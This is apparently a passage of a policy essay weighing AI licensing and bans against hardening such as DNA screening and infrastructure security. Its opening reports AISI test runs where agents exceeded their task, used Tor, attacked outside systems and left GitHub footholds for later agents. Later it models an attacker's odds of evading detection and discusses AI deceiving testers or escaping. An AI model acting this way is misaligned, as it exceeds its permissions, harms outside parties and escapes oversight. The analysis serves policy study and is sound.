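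This is evidence for hardening. The people who stopped the agent used ordinary precautions that programmers had developed against human intruders, and they did not need to know that an AI was involved. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its own staff noticed the behaviour only because an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and that traffic set off a general security alarm. The alarm went off on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

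The runs are much weaker evidence of how often such precautions work. Even 19 independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15% for such actions, and these were mostly connected efforts by one agent. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations, one of them AISI, had found other agents trying to compromise outside systems in the same month, July, and sometimes succeeding.

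The runs do not show what a stronger system would do. A more capable agent might have written code that the maintainer could not recognise as malicious, or avoided the conspicuous Tor traffic. It might also have stayed within its task. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that everything was part of the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, which may have pushed it towards forbidden ones. But agents also went outside the task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

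The incident is a problem for licensing too. A licensing authority would depend on testers like AISI, who have to test dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. A release licence would again have come too late, and a licence to train would normally have allowed the tests. A condition on testing would have helped, such as requiring the tighter network controls that AISI is now adding. AISI already used those controls in all its other evaluations, but it made an exception here because it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

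### Whether a superior planner meets the same barriers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against human attackers will also protect people from a misaligned AI, one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Whatever its goal, such a system must get through the same networks, use the same laboratories or persuade the same people as a human attacker. They also expect organisations to catch most misaligned systems early. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would switch it off long before letting it run anything important.

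That process catches a system that fails openly, but a system could behave well in tests and badly once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers have advantages over a bank looking for a dishonest employee, because they can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

The process also assumes that organisations grant access gradually. AISI gave its agents open internet access to find out what they could do, before the agents had shown that they would use it properly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept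 asking it factual questions.

The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls work on AI systems of roughly human ability and considers them invaluable for gaining time, but it doubts that they would work on much stronger systems. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal, but nothing you do will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Everyday computer security assumes that you know which programs to trust, that no enemy will spend a state's resources on you in particular, and that criminals cannot overturn the legal system that protects you. A hostile superintelligence could break all of these assumptions. Intelligence agencies cannot rely on locks alone, so they also try to make sure that their own employees are not working for the enemy. The project concludes that AI developers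 likewise have to make the system itself safe.

The two sides disagree about whether AI will become far better than people at the skills needed to get past a barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe that much of what remains unpredictable in these tasks is due to chance, and that the best people are already close to the limit. If so, an AI attacker would resemble a large and tireless criminal gang, and good security could cope with it.

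The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie exactly at the human level. Researchers have identified amateurs who forecast better than the professional pundits who might have seemed the best possible forecasters in 1980, and teams with simple software did better still. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it does not establish how much higher the ceiling is. A single maintainer's refusal to approve some code is little evidence of that either.

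Even a far better planner would not necessarily defeat every barrier. Suppose defenders have overlooked 1% of the routes into a system. An attacker who can think of 10 routes has about a 10% chance that at least one is open, while an attacker who can think of 500 has a chance of over 99%. Now suppose that the attacker can find an open route only by trying, and that each failed attempt carries some chance that somebody notices and stops it for good. The chance that it gets in before that happens is

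p / (p + d(1 − p))

where p is the share of routes that are open and d is the chance that a failed attempt gives it away. With p at 1% and d at 10%, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time, however many routes it can think of. If d falls to 1%, it succeeds about half the time.

How well hardening works against a superior planner depends heavily on whether the planner has to reveal itself while searching for flaws. With software it often doesn't, because it can copy an open-source program and study it in private. A laboratory or a suspicious supplier is harder to test without anyone noticing. The formula also assumes that the defenders can stop the attacker for good. In the British runs, shutting down one agent did not end the effort, because it had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and later agents found and used them.

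Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers measured its path more exactly. The AI Futures Project replies that people dismissed COVID-19 in much the same way in early 2020, because predictions of a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, when they should have acted on their best guess. The asteroid comparison also supports the project's case more than theirs, since a government that learned of a 2% chance of impact would start preparing before it was certain.

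Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting AI to a few developers might help to contain a superintelligence, and that some policies they favour, such as releasing open models, might make it harder to control. They would pursue those policies cautiously and change course if AI developed differently than they expect. That plan works only if evidence of this appears before developers have released those models.

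### When attack wins whatever defenders do

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, a bomb turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world without that barrier, where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would soon make the same discovery, and governments could not remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the economy. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people destroy many cities before the authorities gain control.

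Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no world authority can reliably stop states, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

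If a future technology lets individuals or groups devastate civilisation, a partial defence may achieve very little. Nobody knows how many successful attackers it would take. It might be one person with a pathogen or a thousand with bombs. Bostrom treats each power of ten in that number as about equally likely, and estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving a number reduces it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of a range spanning three powers and 5% of a range spanning six. The same applies to a barrier that stops half of all attackers. Over the wider range, a barrier would have to stop 99.9% of them to halve the risk.

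Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing could deal with such a technology. In his example, everyone would wear a device round the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software would monitor the recordings as they arrive, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He presents the system as an illustration and doesn't say whether anyone should build it. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to his paper, complains that critics often overlook how conditional his claim is.

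Even this much surveillance would protect only against some technologies. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. If the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not a single release of a pathogen able to kill billions. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could miss only about one attacker in 76,000. If the software also wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have 800,000 innocent people to investigate. Every country would have to take part, because attackers could prepare in any country that refused.

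The surveillance could itself do enormous harm, since a government able to detect every plot could also detect every opposition meeting. Bostrom accepts that this is a serious danger. He suggests building the system in advance but leaving it mostly unused, and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the data. He would build it early because instructions for mass destruction could spread within hours, while the system would take years to construct. But the danger of abuse would begin as soon as the system existed, even if the technology that justified it never appeared. By his own account, the strength of the argument depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

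Mass surveillance would also be a poor defence against a misaligned AI. Software that watched everyone's hands and screens would have access to every password and every plan to switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection to safety measures that give AI systems more data and independence, because a dangerous system would need both. Watching private citizens also wouldn't prevent a reckless race between developers. Bostrom explains that the leader in a race to build superintelligence may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and letting a less careful rival win. Between rival states, only an enforceable agreement could remove that choice.

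Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence may eventually have to decide whether to accept surveillance as well. If people can ever train a forbidden model on a home computer, a government could enforce the ban only by monitoring homes.

In practice, Bostrom would start with narrower measures in the fields where such a discovery seems most likely. He suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anybody buy a machine to do it. These measures would burden thousands of scientists rather than 8 billion people, but he warns that they would cover only some of the dangers and might not work for long.

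## Costs, timing and whether one policy can replace the other

A permit for every frontier AI company and a background check for every biologist in a sensitive laboratory would burden different people and fail in different ways. Few of the costs have published estimates. The table compares the two kinds of policy on five points.

| | Restricting AI models | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | AI developers, their customers and people waiting for the benefits | Taxpayers, utilities, hospitals and DNA suppliers |
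| Whose freedom shrinks | Developers, AI researchers and users of open-weight models | Biologists and buyers of chemicals or laboratory equipment |
| Who must act | One agency and five to ten American companies, then every other country with capable developers | Several agencies and tens of thousands of owners |
| How failure shows | A forbidden capability turns up in public; too much caution barely shows | Attacks on single sites; a missed DNA order may leave no sign |
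| How to undo a mistake | Release the model later, though nobody can recall one already published | Change the rule or end the funding |

### Money and freedom

The lightest controls on AI companies cost almost nothing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and later abandoned, under which about five companies would each have emailed the government once every few months. A halt is far more expensive, but there seems to be no public estimate of what the Sanders–Casar pause would cost. An estimate would be hard to make because the pause has no fixed end date.

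Cost figures for hardening are scarce too. The lapsed chemical programme vetted people for about $8 each. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in The Scientist that screening is "operationally costly", delays some orders and occasionally loses a sale, but he gives no amounts. At $100 an hour, the 500 hours of review in the earlier example of 100,000 orders would cost $50,000, or 50 cents an order. Software, testing and lost sales would add to that. Monrad and colleagues, who support screening, include cheap and easy access for honest customers among their conditions for success by 2030, so a scheme that made DNA expensive would fail by their standards.

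Securing infrastructure would cost much more. Spending even $100,000 on each of the roughly 50,000 American community water systems would cost $5 billion, and many of them would then need to pay security staff every year.

A law can move such costs to whoever is best able to reduce them. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) give the example of American credit cards in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Cardholders can challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a strong reason to invest in security. A similar rule could make large software companies pay for some of the damage when criminals exploit their products, instead of leaving it all with a victim such as a hospital that does not know how to fix the flaw.

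Both policies restrict liberty, though restricting models sounds like the greater threat. The Sanders–Casar bill would affect more people than developers, because it would also forbid anyone to acquire or distribute superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide. Hardening restricts biologists, who far outnumber the people training frontier models. Under the American research policy of July 2026, institutions with federal life sciences funding must train researchers every year, monitor some research that the government does not fund, and check foreign collaborations, according to Mondaq.

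### How many people must act, and how they learn of mistakes

Much of the appeal of a domestic licence is that it needs few participants, whereas hardening needs thousands. Some of the hardening work also depends on a single agency, NIST, which already has to write and run the tests for DNA screening. A House bill would have it set standards for using AI in cyber defence. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would add methods for finding and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Each task is sensible on its own, but together they could overwhelm NIST, which is already short of money for the DNA screening work.

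States could impose some of the access restrictions themselves. Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress, after Democrats took six more governorships in November. California has considered a bill to require DNA screening, though Gammack warns that buyers could easily avoid rules that differ from state to state. State action makes more sense for water companies, because they cannot move to another state.

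People may find out that a licensing office is too lax when a model does serious damage, but the harm from an overly strict office is harder to notice because it is the absence of cures and cheaper goods, and no victim can point to the official responsible. Winter and Bullock compare this with nuclear power, which they believe regulation made too expensive. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented.

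Failures of hardening are usually smaller and easier to learn from, because a break-in at one water company is a warning to the others. Screening is an exception, because a DNA supplier that catches no terrorists for ten years cannot tell whether its checks deterred them, whether its checks missed them, or whether none tried to order from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

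An authority that wrongly holds back a model for three months can still release it afterwards, which favours caution in decisions about individual models. The law itself is harder to correct. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. An expiry date helps remove bad rules, but one also ended the chemical security programme, which nearly every member of the House wanted to keep.

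### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner developed the idea of the adaptation buffer in reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody will probably attempt them, but she disagrees that governments should try to keep the models needed for such attacks scarce indefinitely.

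Toner's argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever models are the most capable at the time. Those models need enormous computing clusters, so a government can keep finding them. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to keep one ability scarce, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. That becomes harder every year as training gets cheaper. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Preventing terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist can use last year's model if it is good enough.

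The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. A government can delay the end with targeted restrictions, and Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. A government can also start the buffer earlier with better forecasts. Toner praises companies for running trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons, because the results give warning.

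A restriction that delays an attack by a year reduces the damage only if people use that year to build defences. Toner suggests teaching infrastructure operators about AI-driven attacks and getting the newest AI capabilities into widely used security software before attackers can use them. Against pandemics, she suggests DNA screening, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work on many viruses. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

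Toner thought the buffer for one threat had already begun. In discussing Deep Research, a tool launched in February 2025, OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The American DNA policy takes full effect in October 2027, 32 months after that launch, so by this measure the government has been very slow to use the buffer.

Toner doesn't promise that her strategy will work. AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also excludes AI takeover from the argument, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

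### A four-month lag and an 11-month programme

A simple calculation shows how the parts of the buffer fit together. Suppose a dangerous capability appears in a frontier model and reaches open-weight models four months later, about the recent average. On the day it appears, the government begins a hardening programme that takes 340 days, as long as the phase-in of the DNA policy. Since 340 days is about 11.2 months, attackers have the capability for 7.2 months before the defences are complete. More generally,

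months exposed = H − L − R − W

where H is the time hardening takes, L is the diffusion lag, R is any extra delay that a restriction achieves, and W is how long before the capability appears the work begins. If the answer is negative, the defences are ready first.

| What changes | Calculation | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2 − 4 | 7.2 |
| A restriction adds six months | 11.2 − 4 − 6 | 1.2 |
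| Work begins six months earlier | 11.2 − 4 − 6 | 1.2 |
| Hardening takes half as long | 5.6 − 4 | 1.6 |
| Three months' restriction, three months' warning, hardening a quarter faster | 8.4 − 4 − 3 − 3 | None (ready 1.6 months early) |
| Work begins 15 months late | 11.2 − 4 + 15 | 22.2 |

The last row is realistic, because NTI found that the DNA policy came out 15 months after its deadline. A delay like that would outweigh any restriction that American politicians seem likely to accept. In the row above it, combining three fairly modest changes closes the gap, which a six-month restriction alone does not do.

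A month of warning and a month of restriction count equally in the formula but impose very different burdens. Warning may require only some tests and a competent office to read the results, while a restriction makes every customer wait. But warning is less reliable, because it depends on a government's willingness to spend money on a threat that does not exist yet.

The formula treats the defences as useless until the last day. If protection grew evenly over the 340 days, about 36% of it would be in place when attackers got the capability, and the 7.2 partly protected months would be equivalent to about 2.3 months with no protection. Assuming even growth is too optimistic for DNA screening, because a well-informed attacker can choose the supplier that complies last. A criminal can start hacking on the day he downloads a model, but someone making a pathogen must first do long laboratory work,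 so part of the exposed period may pass before he can do any harm.

Other omissions make the problem worse. A spy who steals the weights, or a customer who defeats a hosted model's safeguards, does not have to wait four months. If an AI system escapes during testing, there is no diffusion lag, so there is no protection for the full 11.2 months. New capabilities may also arrive faster than governments can respond. If one appeared every four months and each needed an 11-month programme, officials would be running nearly three programmes at once, probably with the same staff. The DNA policy will still not cover privately funded buyers when its 340 days are over.

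### Countries with fewer defences

An open-weight model is available worldwide the day its developer publishes it, but defences spread much more slowly. In February 2016 thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York, and got away with $81 million. Police investigators said the bank had no firewall and used $10 second-hand network switches. The theft took considerable skill, which AI may soon give to many more people.

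Medicines reach countries unevenly too. By the end of 2021, about 8% of people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with nearly 60% of people worldwide. A plan that relies on rapid vaccines protects rich countries first. Bernardi and colleagues stress that adaptation needs institutions with the money and technical skill to notice a threat and respond, and a government fighting a civil war may have neither. If criminals shut down a power grid in a country with few electrical engineers, the repair could take far longer than it did in Ukraine.

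Some defences protect people in other countries at no cost to them. A browser patch protects a user in Malawi as well as one in Boston, and a large DNA exporter that screens all its customers protects people in both places too. But the screening efforts outside the United States that Hopkins examines are in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, which are all rich.

Good American defences are therefore a weak reason to release a dangerous model to the whole world. A government that wanted to take other countries into account would first need to know how well they could handle the harm. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. It starts by defining the shock a society might face and the capacities that would help it. It also distinguishes coping, which preserves the existing system, from adapting, which may change it. For example, if thieves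 emptied a poor country's payment system, the country might do better to build a new one than to restore the old one.

Restricting AI models can also hurt poorer countries. A place with few doctors may gain more from a free medical model than a rich city would, and its programmers can adapt an open-weight model to local languages without paying an American company. Its citizens would have no vote on an American licensing law, just as foreigners had no vote on the export order of June 2026, which cut them all off. A licence could require a developer to help pay for defences in the countries where it sells its models, though none of the American bills seems to include this.

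### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell offer the most useful test of when to restrict what AI models can do or who can use them. They favour a restriction when other measures are not enough, the possible harm is large, and somebody can stop misuse without stopping much legitimate use. They call the balance between the last two the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and calculate it by multiplying two ratios:

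(total harm from misuse ÷ total value of use) × (share of harm prevented ÷ share of value lost)

A result above 1 means the restriction prevents harm greater than the value it destroys. Suppose a model has a million legitimate uses, each worth one unit, and 100 misuses. A filter blocks 80% of the misuses and 2% of the legitimate uses, while a ban blocks everything.

| Harm from each misuse | Measure | Harm prevented | Value lost | Result of the test | Net benefit |
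|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | Filter | 80,000 | 20,000 | 4 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 units | Ban | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | −900,000 |
| 100,000 units | Filter | 8,000,000 | 20,000 | 400 | 7,980,000 |
| 100,000 units | Ban | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9,000,000 |

When each misuse does moderate harm, the filter is worthwhile and the ban clearly isn't. When each misuse does a hundred times more harm, the filter still scores much better on the test, but the ban does more good overall because the 20% of misuses that get past the filter now do so much harm. The test is therefore useful for deciding whether a restriction is worth having, but not for choosing between two restrictions.

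Hardening can make a reasonable ban unreasonable. If better defences prevented 90% of the harm in the severe case, a ban would prevent 1,000,000 units of harm and destroy 1,000,000 units of value, for no net gain, while the filter would still gain 780,000. But someone who expects a single misuse to kill everyone will estimate the harm as so large that the ban comes out ahead however good the defences are.

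Anderljung and Hazell find restrictions on AI models more promising for some threats than for others. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 toxic molecules within hours and predicted that some were deadlier than known nerve agents. A licence triggered by 10^25 operations would not have applied to anything on that laptop. Anderljung and Hazell would offer drug-discovery programs of this kind only as hosted services, keep records of what each customer produced, and require researchers to get approval for the most toxic results. They think checks on companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter even more. They find restrictions on the model much less promising for spear-phishing, because the requests look innocent.

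### How each policy can help or undermine the other

A licence could require developers to give defenders early access to models, as Anthropic chose to do for its Glasswing partners. For example, maintainers of critical software could get a model 90 days before the public does. At present, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes, the June order lets developers share models with the government before release but does not compel them. Voluntary access can fail. Bernardi and colleagues report that in 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute had not been getting frontier models before their release, partly because companies found it hard to deal with similar institutes in several countries.

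Access alone would achieve little if maintainers had no time to write patches, so the licence could also carry a fee. Drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since the early 1990s. If ten AI developers each paid $20 million a year, the $200 million could support maintainers and pay for DNA screening tests. But an authority that depends on licence fees has a reason to keep granting licences.

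Licensing could also provide the advance warning needed to harden systems. A developer that registers a large training run tells officials roughly when and where new capabilities may appear. Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, that began investing in better software defences because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws.

Legislators can also use either policy as an excuse to neglect the other. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the AI executives who signed the DNA letter called screening one of the least restrictive biosecurity measures. A legislator could vote for screening and claim to have dealt with AI, although the law would do nothing about a model escaping from a test. Similarly, a Congress that created a Department of Artificial Intelligence might see less need to fund water companies' security,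 even though models already in circulation would still threaten those companies.

Toner notes that some supporters of restriction worry mainly about AI takeover but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. This is confusing and also bad strategy, because each improvement in defences against terrorists then seems to weaken their case, even though DNA screening barely affects the risk of AI takeover.

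### Preparing to regulate, and its critics

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to restrict AI but not to restrict it yet. They think that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what rules it will need. They therefore propose that governments collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard their model weights and hire many more experts, possibly including a reserve of specialists for emergencies. Britain gives its AI institute about ten times as much funding as the American one gets, and Winter and Bullock consider even Britain's funding far too little.

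Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock would accept almost any amount. They think a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history. That reasoning is too permissive, since it would justify nearly any programme. Congress has limited time as well as limited money, and if it spends a year on one AI law, it may pass no other that year.

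They take seriously the fear that an official with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or will use them against political enemies, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list and prefer measures that are hard to abuse, such as testing. But those are the powers a government would most need in an emergency. They also set no clear condition for moving from preparation to restriction. They published the essay three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a reader could reasonably see the attack as either the signal to act or one more reason to prepare. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. A licensing law that specified such an event in advance would answer much of this criticism.

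People who oppose restriction think even preparation is a mistake. *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* (Frazier, 2025) calls for legislation that lets laboratories deploy new models, rewards people for adopting AI and helps developers and users share information. Frazier expects experiments to reveal dangers better than precaution would, provided that the errors are "small and diverse". He has a point about hardening, because a hospital that is afraid to use AI cannot use it for defence. But his condition about errors is hard to meet, because a widely copied model that helped people make a pathogen would be a large and irreversible error. President Trump dismisses the danger, calling the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports.

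Supporters of a ban object that preparation and adaptation both assume there will be time to learn. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, told the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." If he is right, a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late to act. Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian states, that powerful AI might itself prevent a war or a pandemic, and that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance soon. A treaty's poor prospects are a good reason to pursue other measures in the meantime, but they don't show that a treaty would be wrong.

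Even people who want only a ban have reason to support hardening. Negotiating a treaty would take years, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using the AI they already have. Hospitals, water companies and DNA suppliers would still need protection from anyone who misused that AI.
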